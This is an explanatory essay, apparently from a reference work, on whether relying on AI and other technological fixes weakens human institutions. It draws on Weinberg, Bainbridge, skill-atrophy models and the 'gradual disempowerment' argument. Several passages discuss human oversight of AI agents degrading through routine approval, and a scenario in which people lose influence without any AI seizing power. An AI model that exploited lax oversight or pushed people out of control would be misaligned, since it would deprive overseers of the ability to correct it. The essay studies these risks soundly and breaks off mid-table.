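# Does relying on AI to solve collective-action problems weaken human institutions?

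## Technological fixes, institutions and what is being handed to AI

A technological fix uses technology to solve or bypass a social problem with little change in people's behavior. Seat belts are a fix for road deaths, and better street lighting is a partial fix for crime. Governments, companies and researchers now propose artificial intelligence (AI) for problems that people have failed to solve together, such as climate change, weak administration and stalled negotiations. One worry is that relying on AI could weaken the human institutions that would have to oversee it, or take over from it if it failed. AI could also strengthen those institutions, since good tools often make their users more capable. Much of the evidence comes from older technologies, because institutions decline and recover over decades and today's kind of AI is only a few years old.

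### Four people and a common fund

In a collective-action problem, each party gains by not contributing, so the group fails to reach a result that all would prefer. Economists study this with a simple game. In CORE Econ's *Experiment 4 Public goods game*, a classroom exercise, four students receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. They play ten rounds without knowing who the others are. Under the rule in CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, each student's income is what they kept plus the same return from the pool as everyone else, even if they contributed nothing.

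Suppose the pool doubles what goes in before sharing it out, and suppose each player either pays in all 20 tokens or keeps them.

| How many of the other three pay in | Income of a player who pays in | Income of a player who keeps the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

Every token paid in returns half a token to the payer and half a token to each of the others, so keeping the tokens leaves a player 10 better off in every row. If all four people keep their tokens, they finish with 20 each when they could have had 40. Real players are more generous at first, but Nikiforakis and Normann note that in a large number of experiments contributions fall quickly, and that by the end there is nearly complete free riding, meaning that players take their share and pay nothing.

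The four could solve this problem by agreeing on a rule, having one of them keep count and fining anyone who holds back. That would create a small institution. Or somebody could install a machine that supplies the good without anyone contributing. The four would then have the good without building an institution, and if they already had one, they might see little reason to maintain it.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared practices through which people decide and act together. An organisation may house an institution, but a ministry can keep its building and budget long after the practices inside it have ended. Institutional capacity, which is what matters for oversight, is the ability to notice a problem, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and correct mistakes. To maintain a dike, for example, people have to notice that the bank is weakening, decide what to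 do and who pays, make the repair, and later check whether it was the wrong one. These abilities can grow or decline separately. Sensors might make the monitoring far better while the repair crew shrinks, and calling the institution "weaker" or "stronger" overall would then hide most of what had happened.

### Weinberg's question

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to his letters (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea further back, to Howard Scott, the leader of the Technocracy movement, who wanted engineers to run society. In a story Scott liked to tell, streetcar passengers rode on the outside platforms and fell off. Laws, policing and public education did little good, so the engineers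 built cars without platforms.

Weinberg himself started from the August 1965 riots in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, which followed harsh police treatment of a motorist. Two days after the riots ended, he wrote to President Johnson's science assistant that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and suggested air-conditioning slum dwellings. Four days later he sent the idea to the head of the riot inquiry, putting the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 dwellings. He knew the idea sounded odd, but in letters quoted by Johnston he argued that cooler homes might hold down the risk of riots long enough for deeper social changes to take effect.

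Weinberg presented his general argument to the public in an April 1966 lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, and in a magazine article that December. Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that a social problem exists because many people, acting individually, behave in ways that are bad for society. The traditional remedy, which he called social engineering, is to persuade or force them all to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. A technological project needs far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively easy. Weinberg therefore asked whether engineers could find fixes that remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or alter it enough to make it easier to resolve.

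Some of his social problems, such as racial prejudice, are not collective-action problems in the strict sense. Others plainly are. Each driver in Los Angeles gains by driving and the city fills with smog; each household likes a green lawn and the region runs short of water. For water his fix was nuclear desalination, and he expected to see huge plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. For war he thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix that anyone had supplied. Leaders did not have to become better people; they only had to fear for their own lives, and in the April lecture Weinberg put at perhaps 50% the chance that a man ordering a nuclear attack was signing his own death warrant. (In the published article he listed the air conditioners among "really fanciful" fixes, though Johnston found him still lobbying for air-conditioned public housing afterwards.)

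Two years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin began his essay on shared resources, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), with the opposite view of the bomb. He quoted two science advisers, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, who had concluded that the arms race had no technical solution, and that great powers would make things worse if they looked for one in science and technology alone.

Weinberg conceded more of the limits of technological fixes than people usually remember. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". In physics, a metastable state survives a small disturbance but collapses under a large one, and Weinberg applied the term to the peace that depended on nuclear weapons. He expected critics to object that fixes are at best temporary, create new problems as they solve old ones, and require social action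 to put them into effect. He agreed with them and said that technology would never replace social engineering, but that it could give the social engineer more options and buy time.

Buying time is a reasonable defence of a technological fix, but its value depends on how people use the time. If the air conditioners had worked, Los Angeles might have used a few quiet summers to reform its police, or it might equally have decided that the matter was closed. Weinberg's argument gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, so it leaves open whether such fixes help or hinder the reform of institutions.

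His other defence has aged better. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, agreed that society was becoming a patchwork of fixes on top of fixes, but pointed out that social remedies have bad side effects too. By his figures, the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour had probably saved 10,000 lives a year. But as a way of saving oil it made journeys slower, and a more efficient car would have saved the oil without the delay. The example is debatable, but the principle seems right that a fix should be compared with what people would really have managed without it.

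By then Weinberg was worried about a technology of his own, nuclear power. People feared an accident, which becomes more likely as the number of reactors grows. Weinberg took a standard estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, this means one meltdown in about 200 years, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, a worldwide total that appeared in some forecasts, it means one every two years. He expected engineering to improve the odds but thought that people would also have to build institutions around the reactors: a small number of permanent sites, a professional staff, and operating companies strong enough to survive an accident. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, he wrote that a nuclear system "once started, can hardly be abandoned", and he asked who would look after a damaged plant if its owner went bankrupt. His model of a lasting institution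 was the Dutch dike system, which professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years. Weinberg had earlier asked whether technology could replace social engineering, but his own fix would need a great deal of social engineering for as long as it was in use.

### What people now hand to AI

Johnston sees Weinberg's way of thinking in present-day "solutionism", the habit of looking for a software answer to any human need. AI has made such answers look plausible for more problems.

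In climate policy, most proposals are for software that runs power grids, buildings and transport with less waste. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions. Much of that cut would be a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because it would not depend on millions of households agreeing to use less energy. In administration, offices use AI to sort applications, draft letters and flag suspected fraud, and some governments want to go further. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, aiming to remove corruption from public tenders. Researchers are also building negotiation tools that summarise positions and draft possible compromises. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and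 International Studies, a Washington think tank, was testing language models as aids to diplomats on questions of war and peace.

The Albanian case differs from most of Weinberg's because a system that judges tenders takes over some of the deciding, which is itself part of institutional capacity. Air conditioners in Watts would have left the city's officials to notice problems and decide about them as before. Delegation means letting a machine decide or act on behalf of a person or body that keeps formal responsibility. A minister who can no longer tell a good bid from a bad one may still be formally responsible for tenders, but has little ability to exercise that responsibility. A single appointment in its first months provides almost no evidence about whether delegation tends to have this result.

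### Three questions to ask of every case

The first question about a technological fix is whether it solved the problem, because a failed fix can still do harm if people dismantled existing arrangements because they expected the fix to work. The question is harder than it looks, since somebody has to decide what counts as solved. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, a policy commentary, argues that the people affected should have a say during development, because design choices involve values as well as engineering.

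An institution's capacity can atrophy when a technology removes the need, practice or funding that maintained it. The most direct way to detect atrophy is a withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the technology and measure what people or institutions can still do. Few public bodies would volunteer for that, so researchers often have to rely on staff numbers, budgets, or what happened when a system broke down by accident. Capacity can also grow, as it did in road safety, an example Weinberg himself liked to use. American road deaths per mile driven are now 7% of what they were in 1923, according to Wunsch (2021), in *Book Review*, a review of a later book by Johnston. Safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better highways account for much of this decline, but legislators also had to pass laws, inspectors had to check cars, and somebody had to convince the public. The technology and the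 institutions each made the other more effective, a relation called complementarity.

Losing a capacity matters if people still need it to oversee the fix or replace it. If streetcar companies forgot how to keep passengers off the outside platforms, the loss did no harm, because the new cars were built without them. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, stays dangerous for as long as it holds radioactive material, so people who understand it have to remain for that long too. Most uses of AI in government probably fall between these extremes. A translation tool in a benefits office can fail without much harm if the office can still hire a translator. But an office that uses software to decide who receives the benefit needs someone who can recognise and correct a wrong decision, and that skill may be the one that staff lose through disuse.

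### Compared with what?

Institutions decline for many reasons. Governments cut budgets, experienced staff retire, voters lose interest, and some problems go away. If an institution weakened after a technology arrived, showing that the technology was responsible requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

Suppose an inspectorate buys software that flags risky sites, and its staff falls from 100 to 70 over the next ten years. If similar inspectorates without the software went from 100 to 75 in the same decade, the software can account for about 5 of the 30 lost posts. Even those 5 are doubtful if the inspectorate was already in trouble, because troubled bodies are more likely to look for a fix, and part of the later decline would have happened anyway. If the staff had instead stayed at 100 while comparable bodies grew to 120, anyone who looked at this inspectorate alone would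 miss a real loss. Staff numbers are also only a rough measure of capacity, since 70 inspectors with good software may notice more than 100 did without it.

Weinberg's favourite example, the hydrogen bomb, has no baseline. Johnston records that in the 1990s Weinberg credited the bomb with the way the Cold War had ended. He may have been right, but nobody can observe a Cold War without the bomb. Road deaths pose a milder version of this problem. Safer cars and new laws arrived in the same decades, so the 7% figure can't show how much each contributed. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by giving the technology to some groups and not others, but they study small groups for only an hour or so. For historical cases, which cover whole institutions over decades, the baseline has to come from a comparable place that went without the fix, or from records of how the institution was doing before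 the fix arrived.

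## How a technology can weaken or strengthen an institution

Comparing an inspectorate with similar bodies may show that its software caused it to lose staff, but not how. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can tell whether a different technology would have the same effect elsewhere. Four possible mechanisms lead to atrophy and three to complementarity, and a single technology can trigger both kinds.

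### When people no longer need one another

Many institutions survive because their members need something from each other. Villagers lend to a neighbour in a bad month because they may have to borrow in the next one. Farmers rebuild a canal's dam together because nobody could do it alone, but a permanent headworks makes that work unnecessary. Once members can get what they need from outside the group, each has less reason to contribute, and the meetings and favours that went with the exchange may stop too.

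Some of the best evidence concerns outside loans rather than a machine. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, studied 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. A microfinance company had planned to lend in all of them, but a crisis stopped it after it had entered 43. In those 43, the chance that any two households had a link, such as lending to each other or giving advice, fell by 11% relative to the rest. In the city of Hyderabad, where a lender first entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods, selected at random, it fell by 22%. Neither average effect is quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but both are declines.

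Households that were unlikely to borrow from the company lost links with each other at least as fast as likely borrowers did. Banerjee and colleagues explain this by comparing social life to a town square, where people keep up friendships by going there. When borrowers have less reason to go, everyone else finds fewer people there.

The Hyderabad lender suddenly closed in 2010, which made it possible to test whether the old ties would recover once credit was withdrawn. A household survey took place six years after the first neighbourhoods got loans, when hardly anyone could still get one. The neighbourhoods that had had credit for longer still had fewer ties, so the old ones had not fully recovered.

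Knowledge can also be a common pool. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who, by working through a problem, get an answer and also add a little to what the community knows. They have no private reason to take the community's benefit into account. Accurate AI advice, fitted to each person's situation, supplies the answer without the work, so people make less effort and shared knowledge declines even as individual decisions improve. If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero in the model.

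Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, appears to be a real case of AI weakening an institution. Catrinescu (2026) reports in *The Capability Transfer* that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. But the decline began before language models existed, so AI can't account for all of it. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that Acemoglu's model also leaves out overlapping generations, and that including them would change its central results. That omission seems serious, because passing knowledge from older people to younger ones is a large part of what institutions do.

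### Skills without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which engineers had automated normal operation and left a person to take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. When this person has to take over, something unusual has usually gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

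Knowledge also fades without use, as Bainbridge illustrated with school subjects that people once passed exams in and have ignored since. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this, but an operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do so.

Bainbridge argued that it is nearly impossible for a person to monitor an automated machine well. Even a motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings is little help, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are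 good, even though engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another, and because most of the requests are harmless, the user stops reading them closely. Approving a plan also gives less practice than making one, because the user no longer has to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer", and adds that developers often train AI on human feedback, so careless approvals could be used to train the next system.

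The position paper draws on other people's studies, which vary in strength. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys taken at a single time link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking but don't establish that anyone's skill declined. People who were less confident to begin with may use AI more. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and those in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did worse on their own after AI had helped them. There is also some evidence from experienced professionals, such as doctors who found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI assistance became routine.

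The first users of a technology are a poor test of whether it erodes skills. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that the experts who now direct AI so well spent their careers training their judgment without it. An institution could therefore run smoothly while these people stay, yet have trained nobody to replace them when they leave.

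### Visible savings and hidden losses

It is hard to keep funding work on a problem that looks solved. If a flood barrier has held for 15 years, a finance ministry can see nothing that the emergency crew behind it has done in that time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes the equivalent pressure in companies. Wages are one of the most visible costs, so replacing staff or freezing hiring improves the accounts quickly, whereas apprenticeships, spare staff and institutional memory take longer to bring benefits. Public bodies don't answer to shareholders, but they have annual budgets, and ministers and voters can shift their attention even faster than those budgets change.

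Cutting the human backup can be reasonable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI system is better than its workers but can fail. Keeping workers involved lowers output now but preserves their skills for when the system fails. Preserving those skills is worth less as the system becomes more reliable, but workers also learn little from a system that rarely works. The firm may therefore involve its workers most when the system is moderately reliable. If public bodies reason in the same way, they will probably be least prepared for the rarest failures, which are also the ones that nobody has handled recently.

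Good output can hide an institution's loss of the people who understand the work. Yao (2026) points out in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that institutions have long treated documents as evidence of ability. An essay showed that a student understood the subject, and a policy memo showed that an official had grasped the alternatives. A machine can now produce either, so a document may be as good as before without showing that anyone understands it. Rohde calls it "masking" when managers see that the work still gets done and wrongly conclude that the machine has replaced the human capability. They then hire fewer beginners and lose the people who knew why things were done in a certain way.

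Catrinescu estimates this delay by simulating a firm where AI takes over tasks that juniors used to learn from. The firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that the AI doesn't cover falls much further, by 41% to 79% over the same years. The dates depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, including one that people acquire this kind of skill only through unassisted practice with something at stake. The order of events is more believable than the dates, because a firm can rely on its existing experts for years.

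A system can also get worse without breaking down. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) contrasts machine learning with older software that follows fixed rules. The older software stores knowledge reliably, which helps an organisation remember. A machine-learning system predicts from past data, and its predictions go out of date as the world changes. *The AI knowledge trap* (University of Passau, 2026) gives the example of quality control in a factory. The system takes over inspection, the old inspectors forget their craft or leave, and new employees never learn it. Then the product changes, and the factory needs an expert to identify which of the system's judgments are now wrong. Employees who have absorbed those judgments may not notice the errors. Gerlach and Lange offer a theory and no new data, but they identify a risk that Bainbridge's operators mostly didn't face, because a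 plant going out of control is hard to miss.

### How a technology can add capacity

Cheaper monitoring can make a previously unenforceable rule enforceable. In the four-person game with a common fund, a player gains 10 tokens by keeping their money. If the group can afford to check only one player in four each round, the fine has to exceed 40 tokens to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a cheap meter that checks everybody, a fine of 11 is enough, and people are more likely to accept a small fine than a large one. Full cooperation gains the group 80 tokens a round, so if checking costs more than that, the group is better off without the rule. The members still have to agree on the fine and collect it, so the meter doesn't replace the institution.

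Technology can also make bargaining easier. Four parties who settle their differences in pairs need six conversations, and 20 parties need 190. A shared draft, a good translator or a set of figures that everyone trusts can make many of those conversations unnecessary, and a group that can renegotiate easily can correct a bad rule sooner. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, better advice to each person can eventually destroy the common stock of knowledge, but better ways of pooling what people have learned always leave the community better off. By that reasoning, software that shows negotiators what the other parties need is likely to be safer than software that advises each of them on what to accept.

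Finally, a machine can take over routine work and leave staff free for harder problems. Bainbridge described an experiment in which pilots with an autopilot planned more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand. They planned less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, because the autopilot was already handling those. In another experiment, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help most when people have too much to do.

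Whether an institution gains from this depends on how it uses the time it saves. It may dismiss the staff it has freed. Beginners may also have learned from the routine cases, in which case the hard cases become harder. Catrinescu concludes that a firm keeps producing its own senior staff only if it gives juniors the work the tool can't do and holds them accountable for it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

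Suppose that an institution adopts a fix, and let K be its capacity to do the work without it. K starts at 1, which means full capacity. Let h be the share of the work that people still do. Each year capacity fades by a tenth, and practice puts some of it back:

K(next year) = 0.9K + 0.1h

Capacity (K) therefore drifts towards h, the share of the work people still do. If people do a fifth of the work, they end up with a fifth of full capacity. The fix saves 1.2 a year, in whatever unit the institution counts, but has a 2% chance of failing each year. A failure causes a loss of 100(1 − K), which is zero for a fully capable institution and 100 for one with no capacity. The expected loss each year is therefore 2(1 − K).

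| Year | Capacity if h = 0.2 | Expected yearly loss | Capacity if h = 0.6 | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Long run | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With h = 0.2, the expected loss passes the saving after about 13 years and tends to 1.6. With h = 0.6 it never exceeds 0.8, so the fix stays worthwhile. (People who do three times as much of the work would probably reduce the saving, but it could fall by a third before the fix stopped paying.)

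Early success is very weak evidence of which of these paths an institution is on. Both values of h give the same 77% chance of getting through 13 years without a failure, because the fix fails equally often whether or not anyone could cope with the failure. An auditor who looked only at savings and breakdowns could not tell the two institutions apart, and would have to measure K directly, with a drill or some other withdrawal test.

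Someone who understood all this might still choose h = 0.2. The early savings are so large that total savings exceed total expected losses for about 39 years, and anyone who discounts the future at 4% a year would come out ahead overall. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, prove a similar result for a worker who uses AI, using an equation for skill of the same form as the one above. In one of their settings, a fully skilled worker has an output of 1 without AI. With a moderately strong tool, their formulas give an output of about 1.11 at first and 0.98 in the long run, after skill has declined. A stronger tool raises output permanently. They find that the danger grows when the person choosing has a shorter time horizon than the person whose skill is at stake. A minister who expects to be in office for four years is in a similar position.

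The illustration keeps h fixed, but real people tend to hand over more work when the machine has been doing well. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this tendency and find two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and complete delegation. A small difference at the start can determine which one occurs. More capable AI makes the no-skill outcome more likely and prolongs the period in which delegation appears beneficial. Their model is meant to show the general pattern and isn't fitted to data on real people.

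An institution has to act deliberately to keep h at 0.6. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Singh and colleagues mention employers that require staff to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating the people who oversee agents and building deliberate pauses into the software.

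This argument assumes that capacity decays without practice and that the institution still needs it. It also depends heavily on how fast capacity decays. If capacity faded by 2% a year instead of 10%, the expected loss would take nearly 70 years to exceed the saving, and somebody would probably have replaced the fix with a better one by then.

### When the old skill is obsolete

People disagree more about whether the institution still needs the capacity. People lose skills all the time and are often better off. Yao notes that hardly anyone now grinds grain or calculates with logarithm tables, and nobody proposes making people practise these skills. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* advises firms to forget some things deliberately, such as bad habits picked up from a partner. People may also still get practice when a tool seems to take it away. *Faster AI,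 Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

The objection holds when a failure would cost little, when the original problem has gone for good, or when people could regain the capacity in time. If a failure in the illustration cost 10(1 − K) instead of 100(1 − K), the expected loss with h = 0.2 would never exceed 0.16 a year, and spending money on K would be wasteful. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives that survive a commitment to a technology. An office keeps this value if it can switch to another supplier next month, even if its staff have forgotten how to do the task themselves. It may lose the value if its data and contracts tie it to one system, however skilled its staff are.

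The objection fails when people still need the old skill to look after the fix, as they do with a nuclear reactor. Yao goes further and imagines an AI that perfectly carries out any task people specify. Yao concludes that people would still have to choose the AI's goals, give reasons for its decisions, hear complaints and change the rules. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the AI has no authority over goals, so it won't persuade anyone who would give the AI that authority. But the argument does apply to a public body that delegates its work and remains formally responsible for the results.

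Obsolete and necessary skills are often hard to separate because people learned both from the same work. A caseworker who calculated benefits by hand was doing sums that a computer does better, but was also reading hundreds of files and learning from them to recognise wrong decisions. An office that automates the sums can safely let staff stop practising arithmetic, but it will need another way to teach them to recognise wrong decisions.

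## The arguments about AI in particular

An office that automates its calculations can still train its remaining staff to recognise wrong decisions, but some writers argue that AI will remove the need for staff, because it can do most of what people do in an institution. Others expect AI to help people cooperate where they now fail to. Almost all of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and includes few measurements, so its value depends mainly on whether its premises are true.

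### States that need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why governments serve their people at all. Elections are one reason. Another is that a state can't run without its people, who pay the taxes, staff the offices and fill the army. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse an order. The argument has four main steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures currently serve people fairly well.
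2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
3. AI will replace much of this labour and thought, because firms and states that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less will drift away from what people want, and drift in one system will make the others worse.

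Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power.

A state run this way could look very capable. They suggest it might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. It could be better than today's governments at noticing problems, deciding what to do and doing it. But it would be worse at correcting its mistakes where that depends on citizens being able to cause trouble for it. The argument is hard to test because good performance figures don't count against it.

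The first step is open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined about 1,800 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. But Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that people now have some influence they could lose.

The third step is more convincing for institutions that have rivals than for those that don't. A trading firm that insists on human approval for every deal may go bankrupt, and an army that waits for human analysts may lose a war. A town's planning office has no rival that could replace it. Its budget is limited, but the council can decide to pay for staff. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, and employers stop paying for the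 training. Capacity could then fall before AI can do the work, and stay low if AI performs worse than expected.

### The comparison with oil states

The main real-world example of the fourth step is countries that depend on oil revenue. In a 1970 work on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy described "rentier states", whose governments receive large payments from abroad, usually for oil. Such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, and it can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation". Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI produces most of a country's income and tax revenue.

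Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* reviews five decades of research on whether oil harms democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Oil money arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner conclude that any curse is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there they suspect survivorship bias, because the small oil states that survive are not typical of all those that once existed.

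The effect of oil on a country seems to depend heavily on what the country was like before. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on income from natural resources and remained democracies. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that makes a similar argument about AI, lists Norway as a rentier state, and Norway is among the most secure democracies in the world. Oil income may help entrenched rulers stay in power, but its history gives little reason to think that such income would bring down a working democracy.

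Weigel's field experiment, *Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested one link in the argument directly. In 2016, a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent collectors to neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of it. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, points to case studies and other experiments with similar results. So people appear to demand more from a government that tries to tax them. But the experiment doesn't show that the government gave them what they wanted, or that people with a long habit of voting would stop if their taxes fell.

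AI also differs from oil in two ways. Oil money replaces only taxes, so an oil monarchy still needs human clerks and soldiers. AI might replace them too, so the comparison could understate the danger. But oil money often goes directly to the government, whereas AI profits would go first to companies. A government that taxed those companies would depend on them, much as it now depends on workers. This might be bad for citizens, but the government would still need taxpayers, unlike a ruler funded by oil.

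*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) already uses this comparison to argue for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The paper also states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to worry about the tax. If a government lives on taxes from AI and pays its citizens an income, they depend on the government but it no longer depends on them. A token tax could therefore protect people from poverty and still create the kind of state its supporters fear.

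*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise against it, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies that grow rich on AI to use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Neither side can show whether resistance or corporate influence would be stronger.

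### Expertise, decisions and personal ties

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) expect the way AI systems work today to cause damage much sooner. They call current AI "a death sentence" for the courts, universities, the press and democratic life. They argue that such institutions need experts who pass on what they know, decisions that somebody explains and answers for, and people who meet often enough to share a purpose. In their view, AI undermines each of these through its "affordances", the uses that its design invites.

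Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses expertise-wise whether the AI is right or wrong, because correct answers make staff less skilled and less valued, while wrong ones either take staff time to repair or reach the public. By the same reasoning, an institution would lose by using reference books or outside consultants, which are also sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Whether it loses overall depends on how much skill its staff lose, how many errors they miss and how much the work improves, and Hartzog and Silbey estimate none of these.

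Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can't help an institution adapt, because it learns from existing data and so "can only look backwards". This is a fair description of software that predicts fraud from old cases, but a poor one of the AI agents in Törnberg (2026), *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, which generate and test hypotheses in experimental biology and operate scientific instruments.

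The argument about decisions is stronger. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of an insurer whose AI selects which medical bills to pay. Somebody chose the system's rules, but a patient whose claim it rejects probably learns only that the cost has gone up. The patient can't argue that the rule is wrong or ask for an exception, and the insurer doesn't hear the complaints that might have led it to change the rule. Making the system more accurate would not solve this problem, because people would still be unable to object.

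They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting a missile warning that turned out to be false. They argue that an AI can't show that kind of courage because it has nothing at stake. But Petrov was supervising an automated warning system, so the case also supports combining a machine with a person who has the authority to doubt it.

The evidence that AI isolates people is thinner. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for the recipient. Of these workers, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. These figures can't rule out that careless work done without AI damages a colleague's reputation just as much.

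The argument that AI will destroy institutions, and not only damage them, also assumes that institutions can't control how they use it. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that sets three conditions: officials keep clear human lines of accountability, staff can check that a system works, and nobody introduces AI where it would reduce a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to do its job. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time and money won't keep to such rules. That is plausible, but it attributes much of the problem to incentives, which differ between a court and a company.

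One of the paper's own footnotes describes an institution that did resist. Commercial legal databases, including Lexis, offered law schools cheaper access if the schools trained students on their platforms. Law schools responded by building free public databases of legal information and helping others do the same. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), a podcast discussion, covers the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, and the case for AI tools built for a single institution. If such tools can be safe, the "death sentence" applies only to some ways of using AI.

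### Institutions as they are

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026 by asking "relative to what?" (He disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped him draft the reply.) In his abstract, which Indisputably reprints in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, highlighted one of Perlman's examples. Imperfect legal help from AI looks bad compared with a competent lawyer, but many people can't get a lawyer and would otherwise have no help at all.

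Some invented numbers show how much the comparison matters. Suppose 100 tenants have a good defence against eviction, but only 10 have a lawyer. Suppose also that tenants keep their homes in 80% of cases with a lawyer, 50% with AI and 30% with no help.

| Situation | Tenants who keep their homes |
|---|---|
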